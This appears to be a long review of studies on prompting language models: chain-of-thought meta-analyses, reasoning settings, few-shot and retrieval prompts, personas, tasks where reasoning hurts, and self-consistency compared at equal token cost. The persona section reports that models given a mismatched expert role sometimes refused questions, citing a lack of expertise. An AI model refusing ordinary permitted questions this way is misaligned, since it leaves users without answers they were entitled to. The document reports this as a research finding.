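The researchers began with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. A text search found 516 that mentioned chain-of-thought at least twice. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers on the same model and questions. These papers supplied 1,218 comparisons on 264 sets of questions. The researchers excluded models trained specifically for chain-of-thought, systems with outside tools, and techniques that take several calls, such as self-consistency and tree of thoughts.

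The researchers sorted the tasks into 14 categories based on their descriptions, without considering the scores. This matters because sorting tasks after seeing the results can produce almost any pattern.

Chain-of-thought raised accuracy most in three categories, by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking a coin through a series of flips), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three, accuracy averaged 45.5 percent with direct answers and 56.9 with chain-of-thought. In all the other categories together, which include commonsense, reading comprehension, classification and translation, it rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

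The average gain for mathematics is less than a third of the 39-point gain that Wei and colleagues reported for PaLM on GSM8K, but the average covers many models and a range of problems, from grade-school arithmetic to physics.

Sprague and colleagues also looked at the ten largest gains outside the three categories. Several turned out to involve calculation or logic. One task in BIG-Bench Hard counts as spatial reasoning but mostly requires adding up steps. The "moral scenarios" questions in MMLU require two separate judgements and then a choice of the option that combines them. A few of the ten did not fit this pattern, including a private set of dialogues that the model had to grade. The explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the gains and did not check tasks that gained nothing for hidden arithmetic in the same way.

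### What an average inherits

Averaging across studies cancels errors that point in different directions, but not an error that most of the studies share. If researchers generally take less care over the direct-answer prompt than over the chain-of-thought prompt, the pooled estimate of the gain from chain-of-thought will be too large, however many papers are included.

When a paper tested several prompts, Sprague and colleagues compared the best chain-of-thought prompt with the best direct prompt. This helps when both kinds received equal effort. If a paper tried five wordings of chain-of-thought but only one direct prompt, the comparison favours chain-of-thought because it had more chances to score well.

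Publication bias is probably milder here than among papers that propose a technique, because Sprague and colleagues included comparisons whether or not they were central to the original paper. Someone who reports chain-of-thought as one row in a table about something else has little reason to hide a poor result. Any remaining bias should raise the averages, so the true gain outside mathematics, symbols and logic may be even lower than the reported 0.7 points. The same bias seems unlikely to explain gains of 12 or 14 points.

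The number of comparisons also overstates the amount of evidence. Each paper contributed about 11 on average, often with the same model or the same questions, so the 1,218 results are far from independent. Sprague and colleagues also used plain averages, whereas a meta-analysis in medicine normally gives large studies more weight than small ones.

### The same comparison on 14 models

They ran the comparison themselves to avoid depending on other people's baselines. They tested 14 models, from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets, using greedy decoding and no solved examples in the main runs. They adapted the answer extraction to each model and dataset and published every prompt and reply. With direct-answer prompts, the answer typically began within the first 60 characters of the reply, so the models were not writing out their reasoning first. Later studies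 raise other doubts about direct answers obtained by asking for them.

The table gives averages over the 14 models. A technique cannot add many points to a score that is already high, so the last column shows the net share of wrong answers that chain-of-thought corrected.

| Kind of task | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 | 36% |
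| Symbolic and logical | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 | 20% |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 | 16% |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 | 5% |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 | 4% |

"Soft reasoning" covers tasks that take several steps in ordinary language, such as murder mysteries and law school admission questions. The task types rank in the same order as in the literature, which is reassuring because the new runs do not share the old baselines. Measured by errors removed, however, knowledge questions come close to symbolic ones. Most of the gain on knowledge questions comes from MMLU and a harder version, MMLU Pro, both of which contain a good deal of mathematics.

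On MMLU, zero-shot chain-of-thought raised the scores of all 14 models by 0.2 to 5.1 points. The sharp drop that Schulhoff and colleagues saw therefore probably reflects a quirk of GPT-3.5 or of their scoring rather than a general effect of the technique.

For the three kinds of task at the bottom of the table, Sprague and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought significantly improved results for each combination of model and dataset. Because they ran 182 tests, they required a p-value below 0.00027. Chain-of-thought met this threshold in 59 cases, 26 of them on MMLU and MMLU Pro. StrategyQA and MuSR, two datasets designed to require several steps of reasoning, showed consistent gains for 10 and 6 models respectively, and the rest were scattered across other datasets.

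One study compared four common chain-of-thought prompts, including "Let's think step by step" and the plan-and-solve instruction, on seven datasets with Llama 3.1 8B. No prompt was consistently best, and the average differences were small. Plan-and-solve's reported advantage over "Let's think step by step" did not carry over to this newer model.

In Sprague and colleagues' full results, every model scored between 18 and 29 percent on GPQA with either prompt, about what blind guessing would give. It is hard to believe that GPT-4o knows no more science than Llama 2 7B, so something was probably wrong with the set-up. Sprague and colleagues count GPQA as mathematics, and without it the average gain in that category would be about 37 points instead of 27.6.

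An error in the other direction affects the symbolic tasks. On one set of logic puzzles with three possible answers, Llama 2 7B got 8.3 percent right with direct answers and 47.7 percent with chain-of-thought. Guessing would get about a third right, so much of the 39-point gain comes from a direct-answer baseline that had somehow gone badly wrong, which can happen even when researchers run their own experiments.

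The small gain on soft reasoning is an average over 14 models with very different results. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained 8.1 points, while the small Qwen 2 7B lost 5. Perhaps weaker models make errors in long arguments about a story that stronger ones avoid. If so, the average understates how much chain-of-thought helped the best models of 2024.

Including solved examples in the prompt can also change whether chain-of-thought helps. Sprague and colleagues repeated the comparison with few-shot prompts on ten of the models and found that mostly the same datasets benefited. The exception was a part of MuSR about assigning people to jobs, where chain-of-thought lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 55.2 to 48.8 percent with no example but raised it from 54.4 to 90.0 percent with one. They attribute this to a complicated final step that the example made clear. This is only one dataset,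 but a reader who saw just the zero-shot result would have concluded that chain-of-thought was useless there.

### Questions with an equals sign

Because MMLU mixes so many subjects, Sprague and colleagues tried to identify which individual questions benefit from chain of thought. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and in the models' chains of thought. Its results led them to check only whether the question or the chain of thought contained an equals sign, which worked just as well.

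GPT-4o shows how the split works. Chain-of-thought raised its MMLU score by 4.2 points. About 10 percent of the questions involved an equals sign, and they contributed 2.4 of those points. The other 90 percent contributed 1.8. Dividing each contribution by the share of questions gives the gain within each group:

- with an equals sign: 2.4 / 0.103 = 23 points
- without: 1.8 / 0.897 = 2 points

The researchers write that questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95 percent of the gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU, which is close to the top of the range across models. The share was 94 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and 100 percent for Qwen 2 7B, which did slightly worse with chain-of-thought on all other questions. But it was below 62 percent for half of the models, and only 10 percent for Llama 2 7B. On MMLU Pro, where about two fifths of the questions involve an equals sign, the typical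 share was close to 90 percent. Chain-of-thought does help more on questions with an equals sign, but 95 percent is well above the typical share on MMLU.

A user also often can't apply the rule until the model has written its chain of thought, because the equals sign may appear only there. For questions without an equals sign, Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when chain-of-thought would help.

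### Planning and execution

When a model uses a chain of thought to solve a word problem, it both works out what to calculate and does the calculation. Sprague and colleagues separated these two steps by having the model write a formal plan first. For the pencil problem, the plan would be a short Python program that multiplies 5 by 12, subtracts 26 and adds 2 times 12. For logic puzzles, the plan was a set of formulas.

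They then compared three ways of getting from the plan to an answer. The model could state the answer immediately, work through the plan step by step, or leave the work to an outside program that runs the Python code or solves the formulas. They also tested ordinary direct answers and chain-of-thought, both with solved examples. The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B. GSM8K-Hard contains problems like those in GSM8K but with larger numbers, while ContextHub and FOLIO contain logic questions.

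| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard | ContextHub (deduction) | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then step-by-step work | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Chain-of-thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then outside program | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

On GSM8K, writing a plan adds 3 points and working through it adds another 52. The model usually knew what to calculate, and what it couldn't do was get the result in one go. This fits the larger pattern. If the main benefit of a chain of thought is a place to keep intermediate results, it should help most where there are intermediate results to keep. A question about where on a river someone could hold a cup upright to catch water has none. (The answer is a waterfall.)

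Sprague and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought is a poor substitute for a calculator or logic solver. They are clearly right about large numbers and the ContextHub puzzles. But the outside program gave Llama no advantage on ordinary GSM8K problems, and it did slightly worse than chain-of-thought on FOLIO. This was because about a sixth of the FOLIO plans contained errors that kept the solver from running them, and the researchers replaced those answers with random guesses.

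### Unequal computation and newer models

A chain of thought is much longer than a direct answer, and Sprague and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this in either part of their study. They add that a truly fair comparison would give both methods the same amount of computation, for example by combining direct answers to several different prompts.

Chain-of-thought prompting can make a model write much more before it answers without improving accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, GPT-4o's answer began at about character 10 with the direct prompt and at about character 1,086 with chain-of-thought. Accuracy was 87.3 percent with the direct prompt and 86.5 percent with chain-of-thought.

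Equalizing computation would strengthen the case against chain-of-thought on such tasks, since the direct method would get many more attempts. It is less likely to overturn the result for mathematics. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 18.5 percent right with direct answers and 85.4 percent with chain-of-thought. Voting among many direct answers helps only if the right answer is the most common one, and that is probably not true on most questions for a model that is right less than a fifth of the time.

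All 14 models also predate the spread of reasoning models, so their direct answers involved no step-by-step working. The later *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found similarly small average gains from chain-of-thought for models without built-in reasoning. *ReasonLab* (2026), a controlled comparison on multiple-choice questions, found that prompts asking for reasoning improved accuracy by 4 to 5 points when the models were not already reasoning. When they were, no technique made a difference of more than about half a point.

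## Experiments that change only the prompt

Sprague and colleagues changed only the prompt in their own comparison on 14 models, but they mainly tested chain-of-thought. Others have since compared more techniques, including personas, solved examples and automatic optimisation, and some have tested whether prompts still matter for models that reason without being asked.

### Eight prompts on ten test sets

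Inder Preet and two colleagues at IBM ran the largest of these experiments, *ReasonLab*, in 2026. They gave models 4,348 multiple-choice questions from ten test sets, on subjects including medicine, physics, competition mathematics and faults in industrial sensors. The baseline prompt asked for only the letter of the answer. Each of the other seven prompts applied one technique:

- Chain-of-thought added "Let me think step by step."
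- An "expert" version told the model to think step by step as a reliability engineer.
- An "inductive" version asked for step-by-step inductive reasoning.
- Plan-and-solve told the model to gather information, devise a plan and answer step by step.
- Self-Analogical had the model invent and solve three similar questions before the real one.
- Self-Generate had the model write a background document and then answer from it.
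- Prompt-Repeat gave the direct-answer prompt several times over.

The researchers tested 27 configurations, each pairing a model with a setting for built-in reasoning. They took one reply per question at temperature 0, used the same rule to extract answers for every prompt, and scored 480,927 answers in total.

Only 12 of the 27 configurations received all eight prompts. Eight of these, from the Llama, Mistral and Granite families, ran without built-in reasoning, and four, from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, ran with it. The remaining 15 were mostly commercial reasoning models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and received almost only the direct-answer prompt.

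A comparison of direct answers with chain-of-thought shows that this uneven coverage makes a simple average misleading. In the table, "cell" means one configuration on one test set, and the matched rows use only cells in which all eight prompts ran.

| Cells included | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell on which each prompt ran | 60.8 | 58.7 | −2.1 |
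| Matched, no built-in reasoning (80 cells) | 48.3 | 52.7 | +4.4 |
| Matched, built-in reasoning (40 cells) | 70.8 | 70.7 | −0.1 |

Chain-of-thought gains 4 points in one group of models and makes almost no difference in the other. In the first row, it scores 2 points lower than direct answering because the direct-answer average includes 124 extra cells, most of them from strong commercial models. Preet and colleagues therefore base their conclusions on the matched cells.

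### Results with and without built-in reasoning

| Prompt | Accuracy without reasoning | Gain | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Analogical | 52.96 | +4.69 | 70.46 | −0.37 |
| Plan-and-solve | 52.88 | +4.61 | 70.32 | −0.51 |
| Chain-of-thought | 52.68 | +4.41 | 70.69 | −0.14 |
| Chain-of-thought, expert | 52.52 | +4.25 | 70.33 | −0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought, inductive | 52.19 | +3.92 | 70.67 | −0.17 |
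| Direct answer | 48.27 | – | 70.84 | – |
| Self-Generate | 47.17 | −1.09 | 67.89 | −2.95 |
| Prompt-Repeat | 47.12 | −1.15 | 70.45 | −0.39 |

Without built-in reasoning, each of the five prompts that ask for reasoning beat direct answers in 55 to 64 of the 80 cells, too many to plausibly be chance. But the best and worst of the five were only 0.77 points apart, and the differences among them were not significant. Asking the model to invent and solve three practice questions did no better than adding one sentence to the prompt. The "expert" prompt told the model to think as a reliability engineer even on medical questions, yet it came within 0.2 points of ordinary chain-of-thought.

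Preet and colleagues conclude that the five prompts all work by getting the model to write out some reasoning before it answers. The results for Prompt-Repeat fit this, since it makes the prompt much longer without asking for reasoning and doesn't improve accuracy. With built-in reasoning switched on, the models already reason before answering, and no technique except Self-Generate changes accuracy by more than about half a point.

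With built-in reasoning, Self-Generate loses 2.95 points and does worse than direct answers in 29 of 40 cells. Without it, the loss is smaller and less certain. Self-Generate probably does worse because the model sometimes writes errors into its background document and then relies on them.

One weakness is that the two groups contain different models. The gain from reasoning prompts may disappear in the second group because those models already reason, but other differences between the groups could also contribute. The second group still got 29 percent of the questions wrong, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the missing gain. Running each prompt on the same model with its reasoning on and off would show whether built-in reasoning does.

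The researchers also used published templates without adjusting them to each model or subject. The Self-Analogical template asked for practice questions about different "failure modes", which makes sense for industrial sensors but not for medicine. Better versions of the templates might therefore raise scores more. The Self-Analogical score is also unusually sensitive to the rule used to extract answers. Each prompt produced only one scored reply, so the experiment doesn't show how well self-consistency or debate works. It also doesn't cover tasks without answer options.

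### Switching reasoning on

For some of the commercial models, Preet and colleagues kept the direct-answer prompt and changed the reasoning setting. The low setting allowed up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per question and the medium setting 8,192.

| Model | Off | Low | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.20 | 73.37 | 73.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.11 | 68.11 | 70.22 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 56.16 | 72.54 | 73.02 |

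Raising the reasoning setting from off to medium added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude figures cover only nine of the ten test sets, so they should not be compared with those of the other models. The change for GPT-5 was larger than either, but the researchers exclude it because they found in their logs that the model had reasoned on 18 percent of questions with the setting off. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has no off setting, gained 2.0 points from low to medium.

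The researchers conclude that enabling reasoning matters a great deal and that a larger budget adds little. This fits GPT-5.4 but not Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude, the low setting added nothing, even though the model used 406 reasoning tokens per question, and the whole gain came from raising the budget. On average, the models used only 7 to 20 percent of the medium budget, so the limit rarely mattered for a typical question, though it may have mattered for a few hard ones.

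They also describe prompting as having a small effect compared with reasoning. That compares a gain of about 4 points from prompting on one set of models with a gain of 12.7 points from built-in reasoning on GPT-5.4. They did not test GPT-5.4 with built-in reasoning switched off and a prompt to think step by step, which might have recovered much of the 12.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, enabling reasoning added less than reasoning prompts did for the average Llama, Mistral or Granite model. The choice of model matters more than either. With the same direct-answer prompt, accuracy ranged from 35.0 percent for Llama 3.2 11B to 73.9 percent for GPT-5.4.

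### Repeated trials on GPQA

A single reply per question can't show how much a model's answers vary. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked every question 25 times under each condition. They tested five models without built-in reasoning and three with it on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. One prompt told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step.

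Among models without built-in reasoning, chain-of-thought raised average accuracy most for Gemini 2.0 Flash (13.5 points) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (11.7). GPT-4o-mini had the smallest gain, 4.4 points, which was not significant. These results fill a gap in Sprague and colleagues' study, where every model scored close to chance on GPQA.

The reasoning models gained much less. Chain-of-thought raised scores by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 3.3. Their replies took 20 to 80 percent longer, which added 10 to 20 seconds. The other models took 5 to 15 seconds longer, an increase of up to six times the original wait.

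Chain-of-thought also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly in all 25 trials fell by 17.2 points, even though chain-of-thought generally raised average accuracy. Occasional errors are enough to cause such a drop, because a model with a 98 percent chance of answering a question correctly will get it right 25 times in a row only about 60 percent of the time. A user who asks each question once would hardly notice these errors, but they matter in a system that has to give the same correct answer every day.

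Meincke and colleagues included a third condition with no added instruction, and many models still wrote out some reasoning. The gain over a direct answer is therefore a poor guide for ordinary users, most of whom never tell the model not to explain its answer. But the third condition also dropped the required answer format, so it differs from the other two in more than one way.

### Solved examples, retrieval and optimisers

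The experiments so far mostly concern instructions. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared ways of using solved examples. It tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 questions from each of six test sets, covering arithmetic, logic, navigation puzzles, reading, social situations and fact checking. All the prompts asked for short answers without an explanation.

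Few-shot prompts contained the same 100, 200 or 300 examples for every question. Retrieval used the same pools but picked the five examples most similar to each question. Automatic optimisation used the pools to find questions the model got wrong, had the model rewrite the instructions accordingly, and kept the version that scored best on a separate part of the pool.

| Technique | Best average accuracy | Examples available |
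|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 74.50 | None |
| Few-shot | 77.83 | 200 |
| Retrieval | 78.33 | 300 |
| Automatic optimisation | 74.25 | 200 |

Retrieval with five examples in each prompt did as well as few-shot prompting with 200, so it costs much less per question. The optimiser ran for three rounds and did no better than the original instructions.

No technique won on every test set, and Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best configuration on any of them. This is limited evidence that the techniques perform equally well, because on some test sets the top configurations used the same technique. On arithmetic, the top two both used retrieval, with 300 and 200 examples, and on navigation the top configurations were all few-shot. The study did not test the difference on arithmetic between retrieval, which scored 66.0 percent, and zero-shot prompting,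 which scored 54.5 percent. That difference is more than twice its standard error even if the two prompts' successes are unrelated, although some of it may come from picking the best of several retrieval settings.

The study leaves out chain-of-thought, which would probably have helped most on arithmetic. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested solved examples with written working on GSM8K, using three small models and averaging the results over ten random choices of examples.

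| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Best few-shot chain-of-thought, GSM8K's own solutions | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Best few-shot chain-of-thought, model's own solutions | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found few-shot chain-of-thought clearly better than "Let's think step by step" on the same test. In this experiment, few-shot chain-of-thought with examples from GSM8K did worse than "Let's think step by step" for all three models, and worse than the question alone for Mathstral and Qwen. (The paper's text gives Qwen's best few-shot score as 83.4, but its results table gives the 87.6 shown here.) Llama often answered first and justified the answer afterwards, so it gained a good deal from any prompt that made it work through the steps.

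In the last row, Mathstral recovered nearly all of its loss when the examples were correct solutions it had written itself. GSM8K's solutions therefore probably did harm because the model imitated their terse style, not because it was given examples. According to a review of earlier claims in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model, also reported that few-shot prompting consistently lowered its performance.

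### Personas

Guides from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourage users to give the model a role, such as a maths teacher or a tax expert. The Wharton group that reported on chain-of-thought prompting tested this advice in 2025 on six models, using nearly 200 PhD-level science questions and 300 similarly hard ones that also covered engineering and law. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, expert personas gave no consistent gain over a prompt without a persona. Matching the expert to the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions, also made little difference.

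Some roles hurt performance. Answering as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. When the expert role didn't match the question, models sometimes refused to answer, citing a lack of expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested expert roles combined with step-by-step reasoning on 20 models and seven test sets, and reported gains of up to 44 points. Their role prompts beat both a plain prompt and ordinary chain-of-thought in about two thirds of cases.

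The comparison favours the role prompts, though, because for most models the researchers tried six of them (two roles in three positions) and reported only the best, while each of the two baselines had a single wording. If all eight prompts were equally good, the best of the six would beat both baselines three times in four by chance. The observed rate was two thirds, which is no better than chance. The researchers acknowledge the lack of significance tests as a limitation.

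The 44-point gain comes from Gemma 3 12B on AQuA, where the model scored 23.2 percent with chain-of-thought and 67.3 percent with the best role prompt. AQuA has five options per question, so guessing would score about 20 percent. The same model scored 85 percent on GSM8K with the same baseline prompt. Presumably it could do much of the algebra in AQuA, but the scoring program often failed to find its answer. A similar problem may explain why Gemma 2 9B scored only 3.9 percent on AQuA when told to be a poet.

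People also use personas for open-ended work, which may have no single correct answer. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and found only small overall differences. The roles did best on requests for advice in fields such as medicine and psychology.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found larger effects in both directions. They took real chat-log requests in which the user had assigned the model a role, and wrote a second version of each without the role. Both versions included the same checkable instructions, such as writing exactly eight sentences or avoiding commas. A language model scored the content of the replies against a checklist, and a program checked whether the replies followed the instructions.

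| Model | Change in expert depth | Change in instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (four sizes) | +18.5 to +19.8 | −24.5 to −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

Expert depth means reasoning about trade-offs and unusual cases rather than giving a generic explanation. In one example, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about detecting sepsis led the model to discuss how to handle unbalanced data and why fluids can be dangerous after a brain injury. Without the role, the model described a standard prediction program.

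The main judge of depth was a Qwen model, and it might have favoured the Qwen models, which showed the largest gains. Judges from three other companies also found a gain when Ji and colleagues had them rescore 200 pairs. Human scorers agreed with the main judge on depth about as well as could be expected. The loss in instruction-following can be measured without a judge, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for reply length. Compliance fell more for instructions about the content of the text than for those about its outer format.

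A persona therefore seems reasonable for someone who wants a more specialised draft and will check it. It is a poor choice when a program will read the reply or when the task is to pick the right answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest models in these persona tests, gained less depth than most of the others.

### Tasks on which reasoning does harm

Average gains can hide tasks on which a reasoning prompt makes a model much worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked for such tasks in psychology research, which has found that people sometimes do worse when they put their thinking into words. They picked six tasks where this happens and expected models to have the same difficulty as people on three of them.

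In the first task, the model gets 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to judge whether a new string follows them too. In the second, it gets a photograph of a face and has to find the same person among five similar faces. In the third, it has to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belongs to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicts the group correctly for 80 percent of the vehicles, but only colour, which is unique to each vehicle, always predicts it. The table gives each model's result with a direct answer, then with chain-of-thought.

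| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, percent correct | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Faces, percent correct | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Vehicles, passes needed to learn the list | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

The vehicle task shows most clearly how reasoning can do harm. After the first pass, the prompt contained the correct group for every vehicle, and GPT-4o usually got them all right by the second or third pass when it answered directly. With chain-of-thought, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score a model would get by following the 80 percent rule and ignoring the exceptions.

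Liu and colleagues highlight a larger loss of 36.3 points on the letter strings, but this compares the reasoning model o1-preview (57.7 percent) with direct answers from GPT-4o (94.0 percent), so both the model and the amount of reasoning differ. GPT-4o's own loss of 23.1 points is better evidence of the prompt's effect.

The researchers expected that people's difficulties with the other three tasks would not carry over to models, and the results were mixed. On one set of questions about spotting contradictions between pairs of statements, chain-of-thought raised GPT-4o's score from 53.2 to 93.9 percent but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73.2 to 68.2 percent. No model's score changed significantly on a task about tilting glasses of water. The last task was to choose an apartment based on dozens of facts. People do this badly from memory, but a model has all the facts in its prompt. On the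 easiest version, chain-of-thought raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 81 to 95 percent but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 43 to 20 percent, largely because Llama often failed to give an answer after reasoning.

Because the researchers chose these tasks to find failures, the results can't show how common such failures are. They do support using psychology to predict where failures will occur. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues' study and found that harmful effects were significantly more frequent and larger among the 50.

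Built-in reasoning can cause similar trouble. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about social intentions but hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which covers questions about what other people believe or want, longer reasoning went along with more wrong answers. This could mean that hard questions lead to longer reasoning, but limiting the number of reasoning tokens also reduced the problem, so the length itself probably did some of the harm.

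### An elaborate prompt for GPT-4o and GPT-5

A prompt that corrects one model's mistakes may cause new ones in its successor. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Imran Khan (2025) wrote a prompt that told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and avoid outside common sense. He compared this prompt on GSM8K with the question alone and with a simple chain-of-thought prompt.

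| Model and number of questions | Question only | Chain-of-thought | Elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 | 86 | 91 | 93 |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88 | 93 | 97 |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.00 | 96.36 | 94.00 |

Khan argues that the rules kept GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but made GPT-5 too literal. In one problem, Sarah sells 15 cups of lemonade at $2 each on Monday and 20 cups "at the same price" on Tuesday. Under the elaborate prompt, GPT-5 replied that "the same price" might mean the same daily total and gave no answer. It solved the problem with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

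The evidence for this argument is stronger for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved four problems with the elaborate prompt that it missed with chain-of-thought, and none with chain-of-thought that it missed with the elaborate prompt. If the two prompts were equally good, all four problems would favor the same prompt one time in eight, so the advantage may be luck. GPT-5 got 79 of 1,317 questions wrong with the elaborate prompt and 48 wrong with chain-of-thought. That difference is unlikely to be luck, even if GPT-5 missed different questions with each prompt.

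Some of the chain-of-thought prompt's 2.4-point gain over the question alone may come from easier scoring. The prompt also included an instruction to state the final answer clearly, and the scoring program took the last number in the reply if it found no marked answer. Khan's label for GPT-5 also has a date in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so it is unclear which model he used.

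## Comparisons at equal computing cost

A technique that takes several calls, such as Self-Refine or debate, may get more answers right than a single chain of thought because of its procedure or simply because it generates more text. Comparing it with self-consistency can separate these explanations, because self-consistency can use any amount of computing to generate more chains, with no criticism, planning or discussion. A multi-call technique is worth the extra computing only if it gets more answers right than self-consistency does with the same amount.

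Matching the number of calls does not equalize computing cost, because some calls produce much more text than others. Wang, Jain and colleagues showed this in *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) with a made-up technique that packs several replies into each call. The technique seemed to beat self-consistency on competition mathematics when they plotted accuracy against calls, but never when they plotted it against tokens.

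### When a vote helps

Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and each chain independently reaches the right one with probability p. A majority of five is right if three, four or five of the chains are right:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With five independent chains, each correct with probability p = 0.6, the majority vote is correct with probability 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or 68 percent. At p = 0.4 it is correct 32 percent of the time. With 25 chains, the figures become 85 and 15 percent. More samples make the vote more likely to settle on the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

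A test set contains questions of both sorts. If p is 0.8 on 70 questions and 0.2 on the other 30, a single chain gets 62 percent right on average, a vote of five gets 68, and adding more chains never raises the average above 70. Accuracy therefore rises quickly at first, then levels off at the share of questions for which the right answer is the most common. Wang, Jain and colleagues also selected questions for which the most common answer was wrong, and accuracy on these fell as they drew more samples.

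Most questions have several possible wrong answers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. If it has probability 0.3 and no wrong answer has more than 0.2, a large enough vote will almost always find it. If it has probability 0.4 and one wrong answer has 0.5, a large vote will almost always miss it. For large N, with p the probability of the right answer and q that of its strongest rival,

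chance of a correct vote ≈ Φ( √N × (p − q) / √( p + q − (p − q)² ) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. What counts is the lead, p − q. Doubling it helps about as much as quadrupling the number of chains.

### One pool of chains

Self-consistency's accuracy varies with the computing budget, so the baseline is a curve. Generating new chains for every point would take a lot of computing, so Mirzaei generates 16 chains per question once, at temperature 0.7. To estimate the accuracy with N chains, a program draws N of the 16 at random, takes their vote and adds up their tokens. It does this 200 times for each of eight values of N and averages the results. N chains drawn at random from 16 independent ones are statistically equivalent to N new ones, so the method introduces no bias. The estimates are less certain for large N, because there is only one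 way to draw all 16.

The amount of computing a technique uses usually falls between two points on the curve, and Mirzaei draws a straight line between them. Because the true curve flattens as it rises, the line runs below it, which slightly favours the technique.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500 show why the choice of baseline matters. Best-of-N here generates eight solutions and asks the model to pick one.

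| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy chain | 543 | 66.7 |
| Best of N, with N = 8 | 4,335 | 71.3 |
| Self-consistency at the same cost | 4,335 | 73.7 |
| Self-consistency, 16 chains | 8,578 | 74.4 |

A sampled chain averages 536 tokens, so 4,335 tokens are enough for just over eight chains. Best of N scores 4.6 points higher than a single chain, but 2.4 points lower than self-consistency using the same number of tokens, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −6.2 to +1.2 for the difference. The interval includes zero, so this result doesn't show that best of N is worse than self-consistency. But it gives no reason to credit the 4.6 points to the model's judgement, since self-consistency gained at least as much by simply counting answers.

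### The first broad test

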